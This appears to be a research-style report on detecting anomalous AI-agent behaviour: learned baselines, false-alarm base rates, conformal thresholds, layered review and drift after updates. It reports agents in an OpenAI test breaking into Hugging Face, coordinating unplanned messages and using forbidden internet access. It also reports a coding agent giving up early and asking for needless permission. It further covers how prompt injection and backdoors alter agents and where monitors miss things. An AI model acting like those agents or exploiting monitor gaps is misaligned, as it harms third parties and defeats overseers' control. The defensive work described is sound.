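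An analyst who doesn't read the prompts can't recognise contextual anomalies, such as a payroll lookup during a room booking. *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Huang, 2026) presents a proof of concept that recovers some of this context. It uses data access, query keywords, network addresses, and scores from the platform's own filters for toxic language and prompt injection (text meant to override an agent's instructions).

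Huang's method computes more than 30 features from the logs and groups agents by k-means clustering, which assigns each agent to the nearest of several group averages. An agent far from every average is worth investigating. This can catch an agent that has had too many permissions since its first day, which a comparison with its own past would miss.

### Learning the order of tool calls

The TraceAegis detector uses normal sessions to learn the order in which an agent normally calls its tools. A count of database calls, for example, doesn't show whether the agent made them in a sensible order. The detector uses only the tools' inputs, outputs and sequence, which a gateway can record without access to the agent's instructions or reasoning.

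TraceAegis assigns each tool a level so that it doesn't have to store every possible route. A tool's level starts as the earliest position it has occupied in any normal session, and the software lowers it where sessions conflict. In the clinic, the agent first looks up symptom keywords and then asks for a recommendation. Orthopaedics comes third in some sessions and psychiatry in others, so both are on the third level. The software then splits each session into shorter units, such as the sequence keywords, recommendation, orthopaedics. A session that visits five departments in a new order passes the check if each of its five units has occurred before, so the detector needs examples of five units instead of 120 routes.

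An agent can take steps in a familiar order and still make a mistake, such as sending a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic. TraceAegis therefore has a language model write a rule for each unit from past examples, such as "knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics". For each new session, the language model checks whether the conditions match. One similar item in each set of conditions is enough, and extra items don't count against the session. This probably reduces false alarms over wording, but it could also let through a session with one matching symptom and several that don't fit.

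Liu and colleagues tested the detector on the clinic agent and on an agent that submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. Each data set had 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal sessions. In half of the abnormal sessions, the agent followed a new and malicious sequence of calls. In the other half, it followed a familiar sequence with the wrong contents. The best F-measure was 0.965 for the clinic, with the language model DeepSeek-V3, and 0.936 for purchasing, with GPT-OSS-120B. Splitting the sessions into units mattered most. The F-measure for the clinic with DeepSeek fell to 0.756 when the researchers removed this step, and to 0.908 when they removed only the rules about contents.

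These scores come from tests in which about half the sessions were abnormal. The best clinic result implies roughly 10 false alarms among 300 normal sessions, or 3.3%. At that rate, a service with 10,000 sessions a day, ten of them abnormal, would get about 330 false alarms and nine or ten correct alerts. About 3% of its alerts would be correct, compared with 97% in the test.

A trial at a technology company shows why it is useful to record the order of an agent's steps. The company's agent looked for security flaws in code by gathering context, analysing the code, checking the running program and then writing a report. Testers hid instructions in a configuration file that the agent would read, and the agent then wrote its report before checking the program. The text contained nothing openly malicious, but the order of the steps was new. TraceAegis flagged 132 of 140 planted anomalies of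 this general type. Liu and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate for the trial.

### Failures without an error message

Pathak and colleagues wanted to find ordinary failures, rather than attacks, in systems where several agents work together. They collected 894 sessions from a research-writing assistant with nine agents and about 4,700 from a stock-market assistant with three, varying the users' requests, the operator's instructions and the underlying models. They report a total of 4,275 stock-market sessions, but their counts of normal and abnormal sessions add up to 4,725.

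The researchers calculated 16 features for each session, including tokens, delays, the number of steps and the number of different agents and tools. They compared several detectors. The best was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees and learns from labelled examples of normal and abnormal sessions. It correctly classified 98.0% of the stock-market test sessions and 94.8% of the writing sessions. Support vector data description (SVDD), which learns from normal sessions alone by drawing a tight boundary around them, scored 96.5% and 89.6%. The counts of steps, tools and agents were the most informative features, ahead of duration and the similarity of prompts.

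SVDD is closer to what most operators could use, because they have plenty of normal sessions and few labelled failures. Its accuracy doesn't show how much its false-alarm rate differed between the two systems. The published figures imply that it flagged about 9 of 271 normal sessions from the stock-market assistant (3%) but 12 of 49 from the writing assistant (about a quarter). Anomalies made up more than 60% of both test sets, so flagging every session would have given an accuracy above 60%.

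The labels also made the task easier than it sounds, because counts of steps and tools predict them well. A session counted as abnormal if it contained an error, left the route that an expert had chosen, or called any agent or tool more than once. Under the last rule, a session counted as abnormal even if the assistant only called the same tool twice to look up two share prices. Pathak and colleagues list answers with missing details among the silent failures, but their labels did not cover such answers, so the accuracy figures don't show whether the detectors can find them.

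Of 438 abnormal stock-market sessions, XGBoost missed 13, and SVDD missed those 13 and three more. In many of the missed sessions, the agent took a short wrong route with no loops or errors, so the counts looked normal. Operators most need a detector for these failures, because a simple rule can already find loops and error codes.

### Testing detectors on a changed agent

None of these results shows how a detector performs after an update. Pathak and colleagues included several models and sets of instructions, which makes their data more varied than most. But they trained the detectors on every version used in testing, whereas a real update would bring a version missing from the training data.

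The TraceAegis data include no update to either agent, and the method would handle one poorly. If an operator added a tool, every unit that contained it would be new, so the detector would flag every session that used it until somebody added examples. The detector would also accept outdated behaviour, because Liu and colleagues designed the method so that new data can add relationships between tools but never cancel old ones. If an update required the purchasing agent to check a supplier's identity before submitting an order, sessions that skipped the check would still match the old units and pass.

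For Agentforce, the speakers' 14-day warm-up applied to new agents, but customers can also edit existing ones. Salesforce's guide suggests resetting a person's baseline when they change roles, and an update is a reasonable equivalent for an agent. But if each update reset the baseline, an agent updated every two weeks would never leave the warm-up period.

*Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) comes closest to testing an update. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a component, such as a shared tool library, and that appears only under certain conditions. Sanna collected 1,198 execution traces from agents running on six models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat V3.1, and ran 36 experiments to test whether a detector trained on one model's traces would work on another's. Detectors were 92.7%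 accurate on the model they were trained on and 49.2% on the others, which is no better than guessing.

This result is a serious concern for any operator who replaces a model and keeps the old detector. It may overstate the effect of a routine update, because most of the comparisons were between models from different companies, and a new version from the same company might behave more like its predecessor. The sample was also small, at about 200 traces per model.

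An average accuracy near 50% also doesn't show how a detector would fail in practice. If half of the test sessions contain a backdoor, a detector that flags every session and one that flags none both score 50%. An operator would notice the constant alarms from the first within hours, but could easily assume from the lack of alarms from the second that there were no backdoors.

### Comparing a session with the past or with its task

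A language model can also judge a session without a baseline. The operator gives the model the log, the user's request and perhaps the rules the agent should follow, and asks whether the agent did its job. The operator can use this method from the day of an update, because it needs no past sessions from the new version.

A judge that knows the rules can also find faults that a learned baseline treats as normal, such as emails that an agent has always sent without permission. It can find incomplete answers too, such as when a user asks for a company's share price and analysts' ratings but receives only the price. That session would look much like any other price request, so the judge would have to compare the answer with the question to find the fault. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that such omissions barely change the shape of a run.

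In practice, judges often miss these failures too. The same paper cites a study by Advani of sessions in which an agent appeared to have succeeded but had not. Advani tried five judges with five ways of prompting them, and no combination had an AUROC above 0.65. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

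A judge also lacks information that is only in the records. It can't tell from a request for contacts that this agent normally reads five of them, not 2,000. The TraceAegis experiments give some evidence of how much this matters, because Liu and colleagues also tested each language model on its own. Among sessions with a familiar order but wrong contents, GPT-OSS-120B alone found 120 of 150 in the clinic but only 13 of 150 in the purchasing system. With rules learned from past sessions, it found 149 and 130.

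When they worked alone, all five models found fewer of these anomalies in purchasing than in the clinic, probably because any capable model knows that back pain is not a reason to see a psychiatrist, while a manufacturer's purchasing procedures are harder to guess. The paper does not give the instructions for the models working alone, and a model given the purchasing policy might have done much better.

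Learned detectors can also help locate the step where a session went wrong. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) describes a method that scores each step by how far it departs from successful sessions. Steps that only carry forward an earlier error tend to score lower than the step that caused it. But a fixed limit on the score can still flag the wrong step. In one session, steps 5, 6 and 7 all had high scores, but only step 6 exceeded the limit. The original mistake was at step 5, which scored just below the limit, so a reviewer who read only step 6 would have missed the cause.

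A judge also needs maintenance after an update, though less. If the operator raises a customer-service agent's refund approval limit from $100 to $200, a judge with the old instructions will flag every refund between those amounts. Replacing the judge's model can change its verdicts even if the agent stays the same. Judges also have to read the requests and answers, but Salesforce could not read its customers' prompts. Each verdict requires at least one more model call.

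An operator who runs both methods can learn from their disagreements just after an update. Suppose the learned detector flags hundreds of sessions that share one new step, but a judge with the current instructions finds that the agent completed its task in nearly all of them. The step is then more likely to be normal behaviour for the new version than a fault. If the judge is as weak as those in Advani's study, though, someone should still read a sample of the sessions before accepting the step as normal.

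## Deciding which flagged events people should review

When harm is rare, even an accurate detector can give reviewers a list made up mostly of false alarms. Suppose a service runs 1,000,000 sessions a day, of which 10 are harmful. The detector catches 9 of the 10 and falsely flags 0.1% of the harmless sessions, or about 1,000. Reviewers then get about 1,009 alerts a day, of which 9 are for harmful sessions. The precision, or share of flagged sessions that are harmful, is about 0.9%.

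At ten minutes per session, 1,009 alerts take 168 hours to read, or a day's work for 21 people. Whether that is too much depends on how serious the harm is. Finding each harmful session takes about 19 hours of reading, which a bank might gladly accept to stop a theft of customer records, but reviewers would spend 99% of their time on sessions with nothing wrong.

### Base rates

Statisticians call the share of harmful sessions in the whole log the base rate, and the mistake of ignoring it the base-rate fallacy. Precision follows from Bayes' theorem:

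precision = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

Here b is the base rate, d is the share of harmful sessions that the detector flags, and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless sessions that it flags. With 10 harmful sessions in a million and 9 of them caught, precision depends on f as follows:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | All alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 10,009 | 0.09% |
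| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,009 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 109 | 8% |
| 0.0009% | 9 | 18 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 10 | 90% |

For half of the alerts to flag harmful sessions, the false-alarm rate has to fall from 0.1% to 9 in a million, a factor of 111. Catching more of the harmful sessions barely improves precision. A detector that found all ten but still falsely flagged 0.1% of harmless sessions would have a precision of 1.0%.

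In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) applied this reasoning to a network with a few dozen users that writes 1,000,000 log records a day. Two break-ins a day, each leaving traces in ten records, give a base rate of 20 in a million. Even a detector that flagged all 20 records would need a false-alarm rate of about 10 in a million for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it flagged only 70% of them at the same false-alarm rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real.

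Axelsson also asked how many false alarms people will tolerate. Nobody had run experiments on this in intrusion detection, so Axelsson relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggested that most people no longer trust an alarm once half of its warnings are false. On that evidence, even 9 false alarms in a million may be too many.

Erbacher (2022) complained in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that there was still no clear understanding of what counts as a low false-alarm rate. According to Erbacher, the data-mining detectors popular when Axelsson wrote could not get below one false alarm per thousand harmless events, the rate used in the example above.

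An attacker who causes many events is easier to detect. If an attacker runs 50 sessions and the detector has only a 10% chance of flagging each, the chance that it flags at least one is 99.5%, provided the chances are independent. An operator can then set a much stricter threshold for flagging single sessions.

Repeated alerts are also stronger evidence than single ones. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a paper on when to respond to alarms, notes that acting on every signal is costly and ignoring them makes the detector useless, so it proposes waiting-time policies. To see why waiting might help, suppose one user in 100,000 is an attacker, and the detector scores each user once a day with the error rates of the example. An alert is 900 times as likely for an attacker as for anyone else. After one alert, the odds that the user is an attacker are about 1 to 111. After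 alerts on two days, they are about 8 to 1. This again assumes independence, but a user who changed jobs on Monday will probably trigger alerts on Tuesday for the same harmless reason. Waiting for a second alert also gives a real attacker another day to act.

### Unusual and malicious behaviour

Lowering the false-alarm rate is hard partly because unusual sessions are often harmless. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that unusual network traffic is not the same as malicious traffic, and that someone still has to work out what a deviation means for the network's security.

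One way to test the argument is to compare how often harm occurs among flagged sessions and among all sessions. If harm were unrelated to being unusual, the 1,009 sessions flagged each day would include a harmful one about once every hundred days. In the example they include nine a day, so a flagged session is almost 900 times as likely to be harmful as a session picked at random. The detector is therefore very informative, even though about 99% of its alerts are false.

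The example assumes that nine out of ten harmful sessions look unusual, but attackers can try to look ordinary. In Henshaw and Karmakar's login experiment, the statistical detector caught only 15% of the borderline attacks. At that detection rate, a flagged session would be 150 times as likely to be harmful as a random one, and precision would fall to 0.15%. Sommer and Paxson are right that unusual behaviour and harmful behaviour are different, but how different depends on the system. Network traffic varies enormously even when nothing is wrong. The behaviour of an agent that only books meetings varies much less, so an odd action by that agent is stronger evidence of trouble than one by a general assistant that does whatever its users ask.

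An operator can run the test on its own log by dividing sessions into bands by score and having reviewers read the same number from each band without seeing the scores. Raising the limit will improve precision if the share of sessions that matter rises steeply with the score, but will only shorten the list of flagged sessions if that share stays flat. With 10 harmful sessions in a million, most bands would contain none, so the operator would have to add staged attacks or also count less serious faults.

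### Setting the limit

The simplest limit is a fixed z-score. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, a limit of 4 flags 63 of a million sessions, and raising it to about 4.4 reduces that to nine.

These figures depend on the far tails of the curve, where real data often differ most from it. Suppose the scores follow Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which looks much like a bell curve but has heavier tails. With the same standard deviation, a limit of 4.4 would flag about 2,300 harmless sessions in a million, about 250 times as many as planned. A fixed limit also assumes that the average and the spread stay as they were in the baseline. It flags a share of sessions rather than a set number, so the reviewers' workload doubles when traffic doubles.

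A daily quota avoids these problems by basing the number of flagged events on how much reviewers can read. If they can read 100 sessions a day, the operator sends them the 100 with the highest scores. This requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, but it does assume that the highest-scoring sessions are the ones most worth reading and that scores from different agents are comparable. If the scores aren't comparable, an agent with a poor baseline can fill the whole list with harmless sessions.

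A quota fixes the daily review workload, even when the number of harmful sessions changes. If reviewers read 100 sessions a day and only 10 are harmful, precision cannot exceed 10%, even if the detector ranks all ten at the top. If an attack produced 500 harmful sessions in a day, at least 400 would go unread, and the list would be no longer than usual. One remedy is to record the lowest score that made the list each day. If it jumps from 4 to 9 overnight, far more sessions than usual are scoring high, and someone should find out why before reading the list in order.

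It also makes sense to review a few sessions picked at random. Reviewers will almost never find harm this way if it occurs in only 10 sessions out of a million, but they can find common faults that the detector has learned to treat as normal, such as an agent always sending emails without permission. If 5% of sessions break a policy, reviewing ten random sessions a day gives a 97% chance of seeing at least one of them within a week.

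A conformal p-value replaces the bell curve with a direct comparison. It measures how rare a score as high as the new one is among baseline sessions:

p = (1 + number of baseline scores at least as large) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of baseline sessions. If there are 999 and four of them score at least as high as the new session, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. When a new session comes from the same distribution as the baseline, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so the chance of a p-value of 0.005 or less is at most 0.5%. This holds for any distribution and any method of scoring. The operator does have to keep these baseline sessions separate from the ones used to train the model, because models usually predict their own training data too well.

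If the operator flagged every session with p below a fixed threshold, precision would again depend on the base rate. Statisticians therefore often control the false discovery rate, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines as the expected proportion of false rejections. For a detector, that is the average share of flagged sessions that came from the baseline distribution. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) proved in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that conformal p-values can be used to control this rate.

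The standard procedure, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, sorts the p-values of a batch of m sessions from smallest to largest. It finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k·q/m, where q is the share of false discoveries the operator will accept, and flags the k sessions with the smallest p-values. In the example, where m is 1,000,000, if q is 0.5, flagging 18 sessions requires the eighteenth p-value to be at most 18 × 0.5 / 1,000,000, or 9 in a million, the same false-alarm rate as before.

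With n baseline sessions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a p-value of 9 in a million requires more than 111,000 baseline sessions. A service with a million sessions a day collects that many in under three hours, but three hours of night traffic would be a poor baseline for the afternoon.

The procedure can fail badly if the baseline is too small. With 999 baseline sessions, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, and the procedure flags sessions with that value only if at least 2,000 of the million share it. On average, only about 1,000 harmless sessions score above everything in the baseline, so the procedure usually flags nothing and misses the harmful sessions. But in about one baseline in five, the baseline's highest scores happen to be low, and the procedure flags 2,000 sessions or more, nearly all of them harmless.

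Both outcomes are compatible with a guarantee that at most half of discoveries are false on average. A day with no alerts counts as a day with no false discoveries, which offsets the days with thousands. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) notes that existing methods mainly control this average, while a user sees the actual share in one batch. The average doesn't help an operator who uses the same unlucky baseline every day, because all the p-values depend on that baseline and the thousands of false alerts would recur daily. Bates and colleagues call the ordinary guarantee relatively weak for this kind of reason, and they give a stronger method whose p-values are valid for the operator's particular data.

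Conformal methods assume that harmless new sessions come from the same distribution as the baseline, but a system update can suddenly make that assumption false. They also define a false discovery as a flagged session that comes from the baseline distribution. If a harmless annual audit differs from everything in the baseline, flagging it counts as a correct discovery, even though the reviewer will call it a false alarm.

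### Review in layers

Another way to raise precision is to add a cheaper automated check before people review flagged events. Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, which was in private preview in September 2026, does this. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, small statistical and machine-learning models first pick out unusual sessions. A language model then examines those sessions and writes a verdict with an explanation. The last layer examines individual tool calls in detail, including their parameters and the state of the run.

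*Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time. The agent calls its listing tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. There may be no error or explicit policy violation, but a count of tool calls can show that the pattern is unusual. Judging whether the user is checking stock or copying the catalogue requires the text of the request, and perhaps the user's role, which is why a language model is useful at the next stage.

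Layers can greatly improve precision. Suppose the language model processes the 1,009 flagged sessions from the example and keeps 8 of the 9 harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. It then passes on 18 sessions, 8 of them harmful, which raises precision from 0.9% to 44%. It also processes only about a thousandth of the traffic, which keeps the cost down.

The 1% may be optimistic, because the harmless sessions that reach the language model are the strangest in the log. If the model wrongly kept 10% of them, it would pass on 108 sessions and precision would be 7%. Google Cloud's overview gives no error rates for the layers, so an operator would have to measure them with staged attacks and a sample of its own sessions.

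Each layer also misses some harmful sessions. If each of two layers catches 90% of the harmful sessions it receives, together they catch 81%. The language model does not receive sessions that the statistical filter passed as normal, so sending it a few random sessions as well would help.

Google's system reads logs after the agent has acted, so it does not delay the agent, but an alert can only limit the damage. The operator must record the text of prompts and responses, so the system would not suit a company such as Salesforce, which cannot read its customers' prompts. Each finding comes with a severity level and recommended actions. These could save reviewers time, though a tired reviewer may trust a confident explanation and not open the log.

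### How long reviews take

The best recent figures on how security teams handle such alerts come from a survey by Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural security software and so has a commercial interest in the results. The survey, published in November 2026, covered 525 cybersecurity professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, as reported in IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining 'normal' agent behavior*. About 44% had trouble defining normal behaviour for AI agents. In a headline on its *News & Press* page, Abnormal AI changed this to nearly half of security teams being unable to tell what normal looks like.

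According to Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, respondents rated how well their organisations establish and maintain baselines for agents. Nearly half answered "not at all effective", while about two in five answered very or extremely effective. Only about half of the organisations kept baselines for agents, compared with 76% for people's sign-ins, so many of the poor ratings may come from teams that had no agent baseline. The ratings are opinions, and nobody checked them against how many anomalies the teams caught.

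Just over half of the respondents said at least four hours typically passed between detecting an anomaly and finishing the investigation and repairs. That figure covers all behavioural anomalies, including people's. It suggests that many investigations end long after an agent has finished what it was doing, though it doesn't measure how many hours of work an alert takes. Respondents most often named false positives and the difficulty of defining normal behaviour as obstacles to using baselines more widely.

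### The alerts before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, describes several alerts and what people decided after each.

The tests were part of ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. On 27 June, a cybersecurity monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for services it can connect to. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym agents, which were also exchanging messages in a way nobody had planned. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

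Another alert came on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use brought down a shared software service. Responders found signs that an intruder had administrator rights on the service, took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. The breach of Hugging Face followed between 11 and 13 July.

On 19 July at 12:03 UTC, the monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related calls, which software uses to obtain or check permissions. This alert started the full response. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37. The next day, they found evidence linking the agents to the break-in that Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July.

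On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, the monitoring tool flagged real activity. The people who reviewed it correctly identified its source but made the wrong decision about it. A port sweep is much less alarming in a test of hacking skill than on an office network, and once people have an explanation for an alert, they can easily treat the matter as closed. From the explanation, the responders could tell whether the activity was unusual for such a test, but they also needed to know whether the test was supposed to allow it.

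Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had already noticed the agents' messages and some forbidden internet access about a month before the June alert. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But important alerts are easy to pick out afterwards. To judge the on-call staff fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts they had seen that came to nothing.

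OpenAI has since expanded its chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software examines agents' actions and the reasoning they write as they work. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

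This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. If the rule had covered the 27 June alert, it would probably have led to a pause, unless the staff had counted anything explained by a hacking test as a false positive. The rule could disrupt a lot of work if pages are common. Suppose 1% of pages are real and reviewers can clear half of the false ones in 30 minutes. Then about 98% of pauses would interrupt harmless work, and researchers would soon press for exceptions. A strict rule about pausing therefore needs a monitor with a very low false-alarm rate.

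OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI tested the monitor on one incident, which it had already studied closely. The test shows what the monitor can catch, but it doesn't measure how often the monitor would have paged staff about harmless runs in the same weeks.

After OpenAI staff described the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident at the Black Hat security conference in August, Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy (cep), a think tank, wrote about the difficulty of monitoring at scale. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that finding bad reasoning in one run afterwards is very different from raising useful alerts across millions of runs, and that nobody has solved the base-rate problem. If a monitor checks a million runs a day and staff can handle five false alarms a day,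 its false-alarm rate must be no more than 5 in a million.

The objection is sound for a single bad run, but this incident involved many. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) puts the number of cooperating agents at around 1,200. A monitor that flagged only 1% of them would still have produced about 12 alerts, all from the same test, and a reviewer could have noticed the cluster. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing all 1,200 would be about 6 in a million. They probably wouldn't be independent, because copies of the same model tend to produce similar reasoning, and a monitor that fails to flag one agent's justification may also fail to flag the same justification from the rest.

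After the incident, OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour in a review led by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The researchers had far too much material to read by hand in the time available, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. Their report found such models unreliable at this kind of investigation. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express, in *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, that the AI analysis was often swayed by the agents' own reasoning and was "very credulous". A language model that screens alerts could make the same mistake every day, and human reviewers would never see the sessions it had cleared.

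## How an update to the system changes what is normal

An update can suddenly change the average and spread of an agent's sessions, leaving the operator with limits that fit the old version.

### Two ways for an old baseline to fail

The customer-service agent averages 8 tool calls per session, with a standard deviation of 2. Suppose the operator flags every session with more than 14 calls, which is three standard deviations above the average. About 135 of every 100,000 normal sessions exceed that limit.

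After an update, the agent checks each customer's address and recent orders before it answers, and the average rises to 11 calls. The limit of 14 is now 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so about 6,700 of every 100,000 normal sessions exceed it. At ten minutes per session, reviewing them would take about 1,100 hours, up from 23 before the update, and reviewers would notice the increase.

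An update can also make the agent more efficient. If the agent now combines several look-ups into one call, the average number of calls per session might fall to 5. A faulty session with 12 calls is then 3.5 standard deviations above the new average and worth reading, but it is not flagged because it is only two above the old average. Fewer than one in 100,000 normal sessions now exceeds 14 calls, so the alerts almost stop. A second limit that flagged sessions with fewer than 2 calls would reveal the shift, since about 6,700 normal sessions would fall below it. It would still miss the faulty session.

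A change in the spread matters as much as a change in the average. If the agent still averages 8 calls but the standard deviation doubles to 4, the limit again flags about 6,700 normal sessions. If the standard deviation shrinks to 1, a session with 12 calls is four standard deviations above the average but is not flagged.

All these figures assume the counts follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Real counts are whole numbers, cannot fall below zero and often have a long upper tail, so an operator should count how many of the new version's sessions actually exceed the limit.

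### Where changes come from

| What changes | Example | What the operator knows |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A newer or further trained model | Knows if it chose the model, but may not if a supplier replaced it behind the same name |
| System prompt | A new rule about refunds | Knows its own instructions, but not those a supplier adds to a finished product |
| Tools | An address checker, or a partner's database that returns more fields | Knows about its own tools, but not always about other companies' |
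| Settings and serving software | Less reasoning per answer, compressed weights, different chips | Often knows nothing if a supplier runs the model |
| Users and their tasks | A product recall that brings thousands of refund requests | May hear from colleagues or the news, but has no update to date it by |
| Logging | Renamed fields or reworded messages | Knows if its own team did it, but can miss a change in a software library |

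Operators know when they update their own systems, but suppliers may change a model without announcing it. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) points out that a supplier may store the weights with fewer bits to save money (quantization), put a hidden watermark in the text or train the model further. Some changes surprise the supplier too. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt. Two were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update.

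A change in what users ask for can look like a change in the agent. Refund sessions average 12 calls. If they grow from 10% to 50% of the traffic, the agent's overall average rises from 8 calls to about 9.8, even though it handles each kind of request as before. Comparing the new refund sessions only with earlier refund sessions would show no change.

Several sources can also change within weeks of each other. In early 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it was getting worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* lists three causes. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to make the agent faster. On 26 March, it shipped a faulty optimisation that deleted the agent's earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. On 16 April, it added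 an instruction to keep text short, which later tests found reduced quality by 3%. These abrupt changes looked like a gradual decline because they affected different users at different times. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model, was unaffected, so a customer who tested only the API would have found nothing wrong.

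One customer did find the shift in its own logs. Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, analysed more than 6,800 coding sessions with nearly 235,000 tool calls, according to TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'*. The agent had begun to edit code before researching it. It also began to give up early, dodge responsibility or ask for unnecessary permission, and such cases rose from zero in early March to about 10 a day. Laurenzo linked the decline to a February update that hid the model's reasoning, but Anthropic replied that this update affected only what the interface displayed. The timing of the rise better fits the lower reasoning effort from 4 March. The logs were good evidence of a change but much weaker evidence of its cause, partly because they came from one company whose own tasks may have changed too.

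### When the log changes and the system does not

Software engineers had this problem with logs long before they had AI agents. In *Robust Log-Based Anomaly Detection on Unstable Log Data*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019) followed a large Microsoft online service through eight versions. By the latest version, 30.3% of log events had changed, and the number of distinct events had grown from 2,204 to 2,763.

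In a comparison of two days of logs about a month apart, more than 90% of the sequences of events were new. A single added event, which recorded a session setting, accounted for 84.2% of the new sequences. A detector that flags every unknown sequence would therefore have flagged at least three quarters of the sequences because developers had added one line to the log. The parser added to the problem by assigning 18.6% of a sample of 7,401 messages to the wrong event, often because it dropped a keyword or mistook a variable for one.

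Zhang and colleagues built the detector LogRobust to cope with such changes. It represents each word of a log event as a list of 300 numbers, with similar numbers for words with similar meanings. It then adds up the lists for each event, giving more weight to words that appear in few other events, so a reworded event ends up close to its original. A neural network trained on labelled sequences of events then classifies each new sequence.

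When the researchers reworded 20% of the events in a test on HDFS logs, LogRobust had an F-measure of 0.89, and the best of four older methods had 0.56. When they trained the methods on a day of the Microsoft service's logs from June and tested them on a day from July, LogRobust scored 0.81 and the older methods scored 0.39 to 0.52. LogRobust found 99% of the anomalies in that test, but 31% of its alarms were false. When the researchers made very large changes to the HDFS logs, its F-measure fell from 0.92 to 0.48 and recovered to 0.90 only after further training on new data.

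A later detector, *LogOnline*, needs no labelled anomalies, because it continuously learns new normal sequences without human help.

Matching by meaning is riskier for agents' tools than for ordinary log messages. It would correctly link lookup_order to its new name, get_order. It might also treat a new tool called send_email as much the same as an old one called draft_email, although only send_email can leak a document. When the logging changes, it is safer to record the same sessions in both formats for a day. Any difference between the two formats' scores must then come from the logging.

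### Testing the supplier's model with a fixed prompt

An operator can't inspect a model that a supplier runs, but the operator can send the model the same prompts every day and compare the answers. Because the prompts are fixed, changes in users or their tasks can't explain differences in the answers.

The comparison still needs statistics because an unchanged model gives varying answers to the same prompt. Some of this variation is deliberate. The software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The rest comes from the hardware and from other customers' requests in the same batch, which slightly alter the calculations. The operator therefore tests whether the old and new answers could have come from the same distribution.

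The cheapest method uses the probabilities behind the first token instead of the text. Some suppliers return log-probabilities for the 5 to 20 most likely candidates. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so −0.5 means about 61%. Chauvin and colleagues track these numbers as follows:

1. Send the letter "x" several times, ask for one token of output each time, and save the log-probabilities.
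2. Do the same again later, with the same number of requests.
3. For each candidate token, average its log-probability in the old responses and in the new ones. If a response omits a token, use the lowest value that the response contains, since the true value cannot be higher.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens. The result is the test statistic, S.
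5. Shuffle the old and new responses together, split them at random into two equal groups and recompute S. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffles in which S was at least as large as the real one.

In symbols, with m tokens,

S = (1/m) Σ |average log-probability of token i before − average after|

Suppose three old responses give token A values of −0.48, −0.50 and −0.52 and token B values of −1.18, −1.20 and −1.22. In three new responses, with equally little variation, A averages −0.60 and B averages −1.00. The averages differ by 0.10 for A and 0.20 for B, so S is (0.10 + 0.20) / 2, or 0.15. There are 20 ways to split six responses into two groups of three, and only the true split and the same split with the groups swapped give an S that large. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.1, which is weak evidence. With ten responses on each side, there are 184,756 splits, and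 an equally clean separation would give a p-value of about 1 in 92,000.

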